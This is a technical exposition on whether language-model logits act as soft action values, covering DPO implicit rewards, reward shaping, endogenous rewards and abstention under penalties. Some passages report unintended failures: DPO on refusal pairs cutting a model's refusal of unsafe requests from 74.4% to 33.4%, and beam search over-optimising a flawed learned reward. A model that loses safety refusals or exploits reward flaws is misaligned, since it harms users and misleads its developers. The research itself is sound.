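Each class consists of all rewards that differ only by reward shaping. Shaping assigns a potential, a number Φ(*s*), to every context and adds Φ(*s_{t+1}*) − Φ(*s_t*) to each token's reward. Over a whole response, the potentials telescope as the state values did. If the potential is zero at the end, the total reward of every response to a prompt changes by the same amount, so preferences and the optimal policy stay the same. The soft advantage is the reward shaped with *V* as the potential.

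The two-step example from the previous section shows the effect. Under its reference model, A leads to a reward of 2 one time in ten and to nothing otherwise, while B always earns 1. At β = 1, the soft-optimal policy has these implicit rewards:

| Response | True reward | First token | Continuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, better continuation | 2 | −0.285 | 1.506 | 1.221 |
| A, worse continuation | 0 | −0.285 | −0.494 | −0.779 |
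| B | 1 | 0.221 | none | 0.221 |

Every total is the true reward minus 0.779, the value of the prompt, so the model predicts all preferences correctly. At the token level, writing A has a true reward of zero but a negative implicit reward, because A is the worse start for this policy at this β.

Comparisons between complete responses cannot show that the true reward came at the end, because a reward of 2 for writing A, followed by 0 for the better continuation and −2 for the worse one, would produce the same choices. All the rewards in a class share the same soft advantage, so the soft advantage is the most a perfect fit can recover. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) accept this limit in *Se-DPO*, a method that gives some tokens more weight in the DPO loss. They use the log-ratio as a convention because anyone with the two models can reproduce it.

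Theorem 1 describes what DPO can represent, but how close the learned advantage comes to the true one depends on the training data, as Rafailov and colleagues note. They also note that any language model is soft-optimal for some reward, even before preference training. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024), which uses DPO to find the tokens most worth training on, includes the same condition about training data and states its assumption that a response's reward can be divided among its tokens.

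### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss constrains only the difference between the totals of two responses. In principle, this is enough to determine the token probabilities. If the data covered every response to a prompt, with enough judgements to determine each preference probability, an exact fit would give all the totals up to a shared constant. The soft-optimal formula turns those totals into a probability for each response, and so for each token in each context.

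Real datasets are nowhere near this. The one in the 2024 experiments has 64,832 comparisons. Suppose that in the two-step example people have compared only one pair, "A with the better continuation" against B, and preferred the former 73% of the time, as the true rewards imply. A margin of exactly 1 fits this perfectly, and all four of the tuned policies below have it:

| Policy | P(A) | P(better continuation, after A) | Chosen response | Rejected response (B) | A, worse continuation |
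|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 10% | 5.0% | 50% | 45% |
| Soft-optimal | 37.6% | 45.1% | 17.0% | 62.4% | 20.7% |
| Only the first choice changes | 73.1% | 10% | 7.3% | 26.9% | 65.8% |
| Only the continuation changes | 50% | 27.2% | 13.6% | 50% | 36.4% |
| Both responses fall | 90% | 3.0% | 2.7% | 10% | 87.3% |

All four policies have the same DPO loss. Under the policy that changes only the first choice, the token A has an implicit reward of 0.38 and the better continuation has 0. Under the policy that changes only the continuation, A has 0 and the better continuation has 1. The policy in the last row has moved most of its probability to the worst response, which was not part of any comparison.

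*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO raises the likelihood of a response when its true chance of winning exceeds the chance the model implies, and that a response missing from the data has no preference signal.

Most preference datasets also have only one judgement per pair. A larger margin then always lowers the loss −log σ(*m*), so the loss has no minimum at a finite margin. The margin stops growing mostly because training ends and because fitting other pairs limits it, so β no longer sets the distance from the reference model in the way the soft-optimal formula requires.

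The DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in the chosen response equally, and pushes down that of every token in the rejected response equally. Where the two responses begin with the same words, the pushes cancel exactly. Any finer division of credit among tokens has to come from the network's shared parameters and training on many pairs. For example, if false salary figures keep appearing in rejected summaries while ordinary words appear in both chosen and rejected ones, the pushes on the ordinary words will tend to cancel and those on the false figures will add up. This could produce sensible token values, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

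### Where the credit lands

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for such distinctions in Pythia 2.8B, a small model by current standards. They trained it on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with pairs of summaries and people's choices between them. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations, then ran DPO for one epoch with β = 0.1.

In one post, someone who had asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers took a correct summary and planted two errors, an offer of "250k" and a "management position". They colored each token by its implicit reward. The errors stood out from the surrounding text, and the other tokens kept roughly the same values as in the correct summary. Appendix examples show similar marks on an invented "busted knee" in a post about running and on an "iPhone" in a post about buying a camera.

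These results fit the value reading in one respect. An advantage measures a token against the other options in its context, so harmless words that follow the false salary should not lose further credit. The colored summary shows this pattern, and the second error also stands out. Because the researchers subtracted the reference model's log-probability, the marks don't simply measure how surprising "250k" was before DPO.

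But the evidence is a few pictures, which Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge are qualitative. They did not count how often the lowest-scoring token was the planted error, or check whether a true but unusual detail would stand out just as much. A detector of factual errors would produce the same pictures without estimating future reward.

DPO's token rewards look worse in later examples. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, examined a correct and an incorrect answer to a problem from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In both, DPO gave its largest token rewards to line breaks and little to the numbers that determined the answer. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair in which DPO's token rewards were nearly uniform, though several wrong tokens did score lower. Both works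 propose a rival method and show examples in which it does better, so their evidence is no more systematic than the 2024 figure.

Zhao and colleagues offer a reason for the disagreement. They tracked implicit rewards through DPO training and compared the fifth of tokens with the largest rewards, positive or negative, early and late in training. Only 56% of the tokens in one set were also in the other. Chance would give 20%, so the rewards are partly stable, but coloring tokens by reward at two different checkpoints would give noticeably different pictures. The rewards also fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Zhao and colleagues call this fluctuation noise, but they measured it over the second half of training, when some of it may have been learning. They suggest that the emphasis on line breaks reflects an early stage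 of training rather than a permanent flaw. Chen and colleagues instead blame the method itself, because it uses the same probabilities to write text and to score it.

A better test is whether the token rewards help in training. Zhong and colleagues took the log-ratios from a DPO model and used them as token rewards in PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the most common reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Ordinary PPO gives the learned reward only at the last token. On AlpacaEval 2, where a strong model compares responses with another model's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 19.5% with ordinary PPO to 27.0% with the new method, which also matched ordinary PPO with an eighth of the data. We would expect faster learning if the log-ratios put credit in roughly the right places, since shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it easier to find. But the comparison doesn't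 isolate the effect of where credit is placed, because the new reward adds the DPO score to the reward model's score and so also changes the total for each response. Some of the gain may come from combining the two scores.

### Searching for likely responses

The value reading also makes a prediction about search. A program that looks several tokens ahead for the best partial response would normally need a reward for each token and a value for the context where it stops. Rafailov and colleagues showed that for a soft-optimal model, the log-probabilities already contain both. With the reference term counted as part of the reward, the same telescoping gives

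$$\sum_{t=0}^{K} \big[ r(s_t,a_t) + \beta \log \pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t) \big] + V(s_{K+1}) = V(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{K} \beta \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)$$

(The paper has a minus sign before *V*(*s*₀), which makes no difference because the prompt is fixed.) The sequence with the best reward and prospects is therefore the most probable one.

They tested this with beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial responses at each step. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones people had preferred. Keeping five beams raised win rates by 10–15% over a single beam, similar to gains that other researchers had reported from search guided by a separately trained value function. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rates fell. They repeated the test on a 6-billion-parameter model that others had trained with PPO. Two beams gave better and shorter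 summaries, but using more than two made the summaries worse.

Better results with five beams are consistent with the value reading, but searching for probable text can also help a model that only predicts text, by avoiding the occasional bad token that sampling lets through. Distinguishing the two explanations would require running the same search on the model before DPO, but the published comparison covers only DPO models with three values of β.

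The failure with wider beams is harder to interpret. Rafailov and colleagues read it as over-optimisation, in which a search finds responses that the learned reward overrates. That is plausible, and it would mean that the logits are values for a flawed reward. The printed samples suggest how it happens. With 20 beams, one summary of a post about a workplace injury goes on to copy the post nearly word for word until the text breaks off. Each extra token normally lowers the probability of a response, but a token copied from the prompt can have a probability close to one, in which case it barely lowers it. This defect could come from the pretrained model as easily as from the preferences, since the search maximises a log-probability that includes the reference term.

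### Why chosen responses can become less likely

DPO often makes chosen responses less probable, even though it trains the model to prefer them. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to push the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the drop in the chosen response's probability on test data as well as on the training pairs. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two responses. If the chosen response becomes half as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, the margin still grows by β log 2.

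Rafailov and colleagues argued that some decline is to be expected. Take responses that the *reference model* would write and average their implicit rewards under any tuned model π:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{ref}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_{ref}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average starts at zero and falls as soon as the model changes in any way. The identity would hold for a model fine-tuned on any data, not only on preferences.

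This average is over the reference model's own responses, so it applies to the chosen responses only if they look like a sample from the reference model. Developers often make the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, as the original DPO paper recommends. To the extent that the reference model has learned the distribution of the chosen responses, their average implicit reward has to fall during DPO.

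If the reference model was trained on something else, the identity still holds but no longer settles what happens to the chosen responses. Suppose that the reference model writes both responses in each pair. The identity then limits the average over chosen and rejected responses together, and the chosen ones may go either way. In the two-step example, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the soft-optimal policy has these averages:

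| β | Average implicit reward, chosen | Average implicit reward, rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | −0.54 | −0.84 |

At the smaller β, even a perfect fit makes the average chosen response less likely. A response only has to beat its rival to be chosen. B beats "A with the worse continuation" most of the time, but its probability falls from 50% to 15% because the weak penalty lets the policy shift probability toward a better response. This decline is compatible with reading the logits as values.

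In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected responses both fell when supervised fine-tuning came first. When they skipped that stage, the rewards of chosen responses stayed above zero, as their argument suggests, but the model did not benefit. Two of the three summaries they print from it are in Chinese script, although the posts are in English.

However, supervised fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, reduced the problem to a single prompt with one-token answers. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. They saw similar drops in base models without supervised fine-tuning.

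If a model could adjust each logit separately, this would be impossible. Raising the logit of the chosen token by a small δ and lowering that of the rejected token by δ changes the chosen token's log-probability by

$$\delta\,(1 - p_{chosen} + p_{rejected})$$

which is never negative. But a network computes all its logits from one internal vector, by comparing it with a stored vector for each token. DPO moves the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may suit some third token better than either. In the "No" and "Never" runs, that third token was often "Yes".

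Razin and colleagues call the shift benign when the probability goes to equally good responses, such as another spelling of the same word, and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. They also found a catastrophic shift in a realistic setting. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals of unsafe requests over others, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented the drop.

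*Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms the general pattern in which probability moves from both responses in a pair to text outside the training data, giving those unseen responses high implicit rewards. On the value reading, a high implicit reward should mean that a response is better than the alternatives. But nobody compared "Yes" with "No" or "Never", and "Yes" became more likely because of the geometry of the model's token vectors.

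## Why any language model can be written as a value function

The algebra that turns a DPO model's probabilities into rewards doesn't use the preference data, so it works on any set of logits, including those of a model trained only to predict text. Rafailov and colleagues noted this and warned that the resulting reward may not be smooth or well behaved. Blondel and colleagues have since worked out the correspondence in full, and their derivation uses little more than the chain rule of probability.

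### Regrouping the chain rule

Write *z*(*s*,*a*) for the logit of token *a* in context *s*, keep the temperature at 1, and let *V*(*s*) be the logarithm of the softmax's denominator:

$$V(s) = \log \sum_b \exp z(s,b)$$

The log-probability of a token is then *z*(*s*,*a*) − *V*(*s*), and the chain rule makes the log-probability of a response a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \big[ z(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t) \big]$$

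We now move each *V* back one step to group it with the token that led to its context. The first one, *V*(*x*), has no earlier token, so it stays outside the sum. *V* is zero after the end token.

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \big[ z(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1}) \big] - V(x)$$

Only the grouping has changed. But if we call each bracket a reward,

$$r(s,a) = z(s,a) - V(s \oplus a)$$

then every response has a probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. That is the soft-optimal form at β = 1, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty because a base model has no reference model. Solving for the logit gives the opposite direction, *z*(*s*,*a*) = *r*(*s*,*a*) + *V*(*s* ⊕ *a*), which is the soft Bellman equation. Blondel and colleagues prove that the map is one-to-one: each table of logits has exactly one matching table of token rewards, and each table of rewards has one matching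 table of logits.

Getting logits from rewards takes the exponentially long backward calculation described earlier. Getting the rewards along a response from its logits takes far less computation, because you only sum over the vocabulary once per position. For a ten-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about a million terms.

The reference model in the two-step example makes a good test case, since no reward has touched it. It picks A or B with equal probability, and after A it writes the better continuation one time in ten. These logits produce that behavior:

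| Token | Logit | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.3 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| Better continuation, after A | 0 | 0 |
| Worse continuation, after A | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The totals are −2.3 for A with the better continuation, −0.1 for A with the worse one, and 0 for B. Exponentiating and rescaling them gives back the model's probabilities of 5%, 45% and 50%. So the untuned model is exactly soft-optimal, but for a reward that reflects only how common each text is. That reward puts the worse continuation 2.2 points above the better one, whereas the people in the example rated the worse one 0 and the better one 2.

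In a summary for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Blondel and colleagues connect the result to planning, writing that a perfect next-word predictor is "inherently acting as if it had planned out its entire response". As the backward calculation showed, that is true of logits that match a reward fixed in advance. But the proof treats logits as a table with a free entry for every context, while a real network has to compute them from the text so far. For a network whose logits are each off by at most ε, the paper bounds the KL divergence from the ideal distribution by 2*T*ε, where *T* is the maximum length. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which guarantees very little. Experiments on synthetic models small enough to compute the sums exactly confirmed that a next-token model and a whole-sequence model reach the same minimum loss, and that the map converts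 the logits of one into those of the other.

### Extracting a reward from next-token prediction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, reached the same formula from another direction and put it to use. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which takes recorded behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. One standard version searches for the action values that maximise

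$$\sum_{i,t} \Big[ Q(s_t^i,a_t^i) - \alpha \log \sum_b \exp\big(Q(s_t^i,b)/\alpha\big) \Big]$$

over the recorded steps, where α is the weight of the entropy bonus. Each bracket is α times the log-probability of the recorded action under a softmax of *Q*/α. The objective is therefore the log-likelihood of the data, which is what next-token prediction maximises, and the logits that pretraining finds also solve the inverse problem. (*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had already described inverse soft Q-learning as maximum likelihood plus a term that links successive contexts.)

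Li and colleagues call the resulting reward *endogenous*. Summed over a response, it comes to

$$\hat r(y) = \alpha \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

or the response's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt. They prove that this reward predicts preferences well if the model is close to the "expert" who wrote the training text, and if that expert was soft-optimal for the true reward. The second condition carries the argument. It amounts to assuming that people write things in proportion to the exponential of how good those things are. Take the popular misconception from the first section, where a good base model puts 71% on a false "yes". With α = 1, the endogenous reward for "yes" is about 0.9 higher than for "no".

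The experiments were still encouraging. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better of two responses, the endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time. The best of four purpose-trained reward models scored 70.1%, and the best rival method without extra training scored 64.6%. The endogenous reward scored 84.7% on chat but only 49.4%, about chance, on the pairs that the benchmark classes as hard. On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers many different users' preferences, it averaged 59.3%, against 56.9% for the next best method. Li and colleagues also used it as the reward for training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the model's average score on five math benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8.

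Two details weaken the link between these numbers and the theorem. The RM-Bench comparison scored responses with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show how good a reward pretraining alone provides. The total was also discounted, according to the appendix. In the Multifaceted-Bench and math experiments, each token counted 5% less than the one before, so the first 14 tokens carried about half of the weight in a long response. With a discount, the *V* terms no longer cancel along the response, and the score depends on quantities that next-token training does not determine.

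*LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, takes the equivalence further and states that a language model's logits "are inherently the soft Q-functions". This is true in the sense of the proof, but the proof applies equally to a network with random weights or a table of word counts. A fine-tuned model's logits will always match some reward, as they did before fine-tuning, so we can't use the match to determine whether fine-tuning turned predictions into values.

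### What behavior leaves undetermined

Suppose we add 3 to both logits in the context after A. The softmax probabilities don't change, so the model behaves the same. But *V* in that context rises from 2.3 to 5.3, so the implied reward of A falls from −2.3 to −5.3, and the reward of whichever continuation follows rises by 3. The total rewards of the two responses that begin with A therefore stay at −2.3 and −0.1. In any model, adding 3 to every logit in a context raises the reward of the token chosen there by 3 and lowers the reward of the token before it by 3. If the context is the prompt itself, there is no earlier token whose reward falls, so the total reward of every response to that prompt rises by 3 and the differences between responses stay the same.

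Choosing these constants is a form of reward shaping, since each choice picks out one member of a class of rewards that differ only by shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved the general result for agents with an entropy bonus. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward makes that policy soft-optimal with those values. With *N* tokens in the vocabulary, a reward has *N* numbers per context, but the probabilities determine only *N* − 1 because they add up to one, so the value assigned to the context fixes the remaining number. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general state and action spaces, where rewards are again recoverable only up to shaping and changes to events that never occur.

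One permitted choice is to set every value to zero, which makes each token's reward equal to its log-probability. The model then looks like an agent that considers only the next token. Putting the whole reward at the end of the response makes the same model look like an agent that plans its response from the first word. Sampling from the model can't distinguish these descriptions, because both give the same token probabilities.

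Behavior doesn't determine β or the reference model either. Doubling β and all the rewards leaves the policy the same, and if the reference is the model itself, a reward of zero everywhere explains its behavior.

Cao and colleagues found that we can recover an agent's reward up to a constant if we observe the agent under two different discount rates, or in environments that differ enough, while its reward stays the same. A model that only writes text meets neither condition, because text generation has no discount and the environment always does the same thing, which is to add the new token to the end of the text. A model that uses tools might meet the second condition if an experimenter changed how the tools respond.

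The discounted totals of Li and colleagues have this problem. With a 5% discount, adding 3 to every logit in a response's second context lowers the response's total by 0.15, although the model would write exactly the same text. Two networks with identical behavior could therefore rank a pair of responses differently.

### When confidence becomes the reward

Training a model on its own endogenous reward is an odd thing to do, because the model is already soft-optimal for it. Reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus of weight α would leave the policy where it started. If training improves anything, it must be because the experimenters weakened the bonus or replaced it. With a KL penalty of weight β measured from the starting model, the soft-optimal policy is

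$$\pi_{new}(y \mid x) \propto \pi(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

which sharpens the original distribution and leaves the ranking of responses alone. Li and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01. Taken literally, with α = 1 and no discount, the formula raises every probability to the power of 101. In the two-step example, the odds of B over "A with the worse continuation" would go from 1.1 to 1 to about 42,000 to 1. Li and colleagues also prove a tighter bound on how far the retrained model can fall short of the expert, one that grows with the length of the response instead of its square. The policy in that theorem has no entropy bonus at all, so it would write the single most probable response every time.

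This may be welcome for math problems, since the most probable answer is often right. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on open-ended writing, using each token's log-probability as its reward, and found what they call triviality bias. Without a penalty, the best policy for this reward puts all its probability on the most likely token, which is the same collapse that Korbak and colleagues described. In practice, the writing drifted towards stock phrases and lost variety.

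The scores did not collapse, however. Training a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already fine-tuned on good writing, on log-probabilities raised its score on a long-form writing benchmark from 83.1 to 84.5 but lowered its creative continuation score from 85.8 to 84.7. DeepWriter-8B, a model built for writing, improved on most measures but fell from 70.6 to 69.6 on literature and arts. Wang and colleagues propose a correction that adds a bonus for tokens to which the writing-tuned model gives a higher probability than its predecessor did, and shrinks the bonus to zero as a token's probability approaches 1. This correction raised the literature and arts score to 74.2. On math, where plain log-probabilities had already raised the average from 44.1 to 48.9, it added only 1.3 points more. Other language models judged the writing, so small differences deserve little weight, but the pattern is what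 one would expect if the "reward" was measuring how ordinary a token is.

### Predicting logits from a known reward

The value reading would say more if it took a reward from somewhere other than the logits. Suppose developers know the reward they used, the value of β and the reference model. For answers one token long, the soft-optimal formula then makes a prediction with nothing left to adjust:

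$$\log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} - \log \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)} = \frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\beta}$$

With β = 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 0, fine-tuning should have shifted the log-odds by 10. If it shifted them by 3 or 30 instead, the logits are not soft action values for that reward at that β, though they may fit another reward. Longer responses are harder to check because the value of the possible continuations has to be estimated, but sampling from the reference model can give a rough estimate.

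### Changing the stakes but not the evidence

A second kind of evidence comes from raising the penalty for a wrong answer, which changes the value of answering but not the chance that the answer is right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns nothing. For a model that is 80% sure, answering is worth 0.6 points when λ = 1 and −1 when λ = 9. If its logits are values for this score, they should shift from favoring the answer to favoring "I don't know" as λ rises from 1 to 9.

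Several groups have written such penalties into prompts. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. The models' stated confidence hardly changed, which is what we would expect if it reports a belief. But the models also kept answering almost every question. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5 mini averaged −0.54 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. It would have averaged −0.09 if it had applied the optimal rule to its own stated confidence.

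In other studies, abstention responded more to the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B abstained more as the prompt demanded more confidence, though a one-point rise in its own confidence offset only about a two-thirds-point rise in the threshold. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models penalties of up to 100 points and told them to maximise expected reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that the stated penalties only partly moved abstention.

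Moon's own experiment comes closest to holding the evidence fixed. The prompt shows a model its own earlier answer, the probability *c* that the answer is correct, and a scoring rule that gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. Instead of counting replies, Moon measures the probability the model assigns to the letter that means "give the answer". The main set has 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at release. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring *t*, these checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31.

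That scale suits an agent that switches abruptly at the threshold, but a soft-optimal agent switches gradually. If the reference model has no preference between answering and abstaining, and the log-odds of answering are (*c* − *t*)/β, the same calculation gives 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.037 at β = 0.4. The low average alone is therefore compatible with soft action values and a large β. A better statistic is the stated probability at which a model is equally likely to answer or abstain. For a soft-optimal model, it should rise one for one with *t* at any β, as long as the reference model's preference stays constant. When Moon raised *t* by 0.40, this point rose by only 0.07 to 0.31 in two of the four model families and fell in a third. In the fourth, the response to *c* was too flat to locate the point.

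Wording affected abstention much more than stakes did. In ordinary question answering, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at *t* = 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. For Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, the change was about three points, despite their better scores on the probe.

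These failures are evidence against the claim that the logits are values for the score written in the prompt, but they don't rule out values for the reward used in training. If human raters preferred an answer to "I don't know" whatever the prompt said about points, a model could be soft-optimal for their approval and ignore the penalties. Even a model that did respond to the penalties might just be predicting text well, since a careful writer would probably hedge after reading about a 100-point penalty. A clearer test would give the same prompts to a base model and its tuned version and measure whether fine-tuning increased the response to stakes. Moon's main set begins after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't be used for this comparison.

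### Predicting behavior in new situations

If both readings can describe the behavior we have already seen, we can compare them by how well they predict behavior we haven't. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify a similar idea. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. To score a proposed goal, they find the soft-optimal policy for it that best predicts the observed actions, then subtract the score of a uniformly random guess from that policy's score.

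In their example, a mouse heads towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal policy for getting cheese predicts the mouse's moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went for the cheese would score 0.69. Doubling the value of cheese doesn't change the score, because the method fits β to the behavior.

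The measure would need two changes to work for a language model. First, the baseline should be the reference model instead of a random guess, because almost any policy that respects grammar would predict text better than random guessing. Second, the reward has to come from a limited family and stay fixed when the prompts change. With no limit on the reward, the one-to-one map guarantees a perfect fit to the old contexts, so that fit is no evidence of how the model will behave in new ones.

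One of Moon's further experiments shows how a value reading can fail at this point. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer only when its estimated chance of being right exceeded the threshold in the prompt, using four thresholds. The tuned model answered 64% of questions at a threshold of 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, as an agent weighing its chances might. But when Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered 93% of the time, although the added line changed neither the score nor the evidence.

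## Which training methods bring logits close to soft-optimal values

The reward, β and the reference model determine a soft-optimal model's logits. Real training runs stop before reaching that optimum, use limited samples and sometimes optimize a different objective, so how well the action-value reading fits a model depends on its training.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, full convergence would raise the log-odds of a right answer by 1/β. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and β = 0.1, the soft-optimal model is right 99.98% of the time. If training only reaches 90%, the log-odds have risen by 3.6 instead of 10, and the model looks like the soft optimum for β = 0.28. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, show that along an idealised training path the model's divergence from π\* equals the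 divergence between two coin flips, one with the current success rate and one with the target rate. In this example the divergence is 0.54, which puts the model's penalized reward 0.054 below the optimum.

### Supervised fine-tuning and DPO

At its optimum, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduces the demonstrators' distribution. This distribution, like any other, is soft-optimal for some reward, and *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) constructs that reward for a toy model. The reward is positive where the reference model gives an output too little probability and negative where it gives too much. For a language model, such a reward would measure how much more often demonstrators write a response than the reference model does. So after ordinary SFT, the logits are action values only in the sense that any model's logits are.

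Supervised training can have a soft-optimal target if developers use a reward to select or weight the data. Suppose they sample responses from the reference model and weight each one's loss by exp(*r*/β). The weighted frequencies are then proportional to π_ref exp(*r*/β), so π\* minimizes the cross-entropy loss. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) lists this method, advantage-weighted regression, among those that share the soft-optimal target. If developers instead keep only the correct responses and weight them equally, the target is the limit of π\* as β goes to zero.

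The choice of loss still affects the result when the network can't match its target exactly. As Lambert explains, SFT then tends to spread probability over everything in the target, while reinforcement learning can leave out some good responses.

DPO's target is the soft optimum if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and the data cover every response. Clavier and colleagues tested DPO when the first condition fails, using three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1 and a uniform reference policy. They generated 10,000 pairs in which the better option always won. DPO converged to the wrong policy, while their own method, which uses the rewards directly, converged to π\*. Because the better option won every time, the choices contained no information about the size of the differences in reward.

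### PPO and the placement of the KL penalty

PPO generates responses with the current model, estimates each token's advantage with a separate value network (the critic), and takes several gradient steps on the batch. RLHF developers usually subtract the KL penalty from the reward. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that subtracting the standard log-ratio penalty this way gives the correct gradient on average when the responses come from the current model. PPO with this penalty therefore targets the soft optimum.

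Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for RLVR, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average instead of using a critic. It also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, and Shah and colleagues show that this version does not optimize the intended objective.

For answers one token long, we can work out what it optimizes instead. The penalty's gradient weights each sampled token by π_ref/π, and averaging this over the model's own samples gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, *D*_KL(π_ref‖π). Leaving aside GRPO's other modifications, the optimum is then

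$$\pi(a) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{ref}(a)}{\lambda - r(a)}$$

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives 50% each to a right answer worth 1 and a wrong answer worth 0, and β = 0.1. The soft optimum puts 99.995% on the right answer, but this policy puts only 95.2% there. Its log-odds are 3.0 instead of 10, so someone who multiplied them by β to recover the reward difference would get 0.3 instead of 1. Longer responses add another error, because the penalty in the loss ignores how a token affects the divergence of the tokens after it.

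Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition math with several versions of the penalty. The models trained with the correct gradient did better on math and on science questions outside the training domain. Training was stable with GRPO's version despite its bias, but it collapsed when they put the same estimate of the divergence into the reward.

### Training that stops early

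Developers rarely run reinforcement learning until the policy stops changing. A simple model of unfinished training has no KL penalty at all. Each step adds η times a response's advantage to its log-probability, then rescales the probabilities:

$$\log \pi_{k+1}(y) = \log \pi_k(y) + \eta\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_k\big) - c_k$$

Here *r̄_k* is the average reward under the current policy. Like the rescaling constant *c_k*, it is the same for every response, so after *K* steps that start from the reference model we have

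$$\pi_K(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\, \exp\big(K\eta\, r(y)\big)$$

This is the soft-optimal policy for β = 1/(*K*η). Fifty steps with η = 0.1 give the same policy as full convergence with β = 0.2. If training also includes a penalty of weight β and the steps are small, the effective value is β/(1 − exp(−β*K*η)), which falls towards β as training continues. The logits still measure reward, but their scale depends on when training stopped.

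Single tokens are more complicated, because a token's advantage depends on what the current model would write next. In the two-step example, A is worth only 0.2 at first, because the model rarely follows it with the better continuation, while B is worth 1, so early updates make A less likely. Meanwhile, the model learns the better continuation, until A is worth almost 2 and the updates start to make it more likely. A's logit accumulates all these advantages, including those calculated when the model still rarely chose the better continuation.

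How much the early advantages matter depends on the step size. Each row below has *K*η = 4, with exact advantages and an update in every context at each step:

| Steps (*K*) | Step size (η) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 68.5% |
| 40 | 0.1 | 83.3% |
| Soft optimum, β = 0.25 | | 84.6% |

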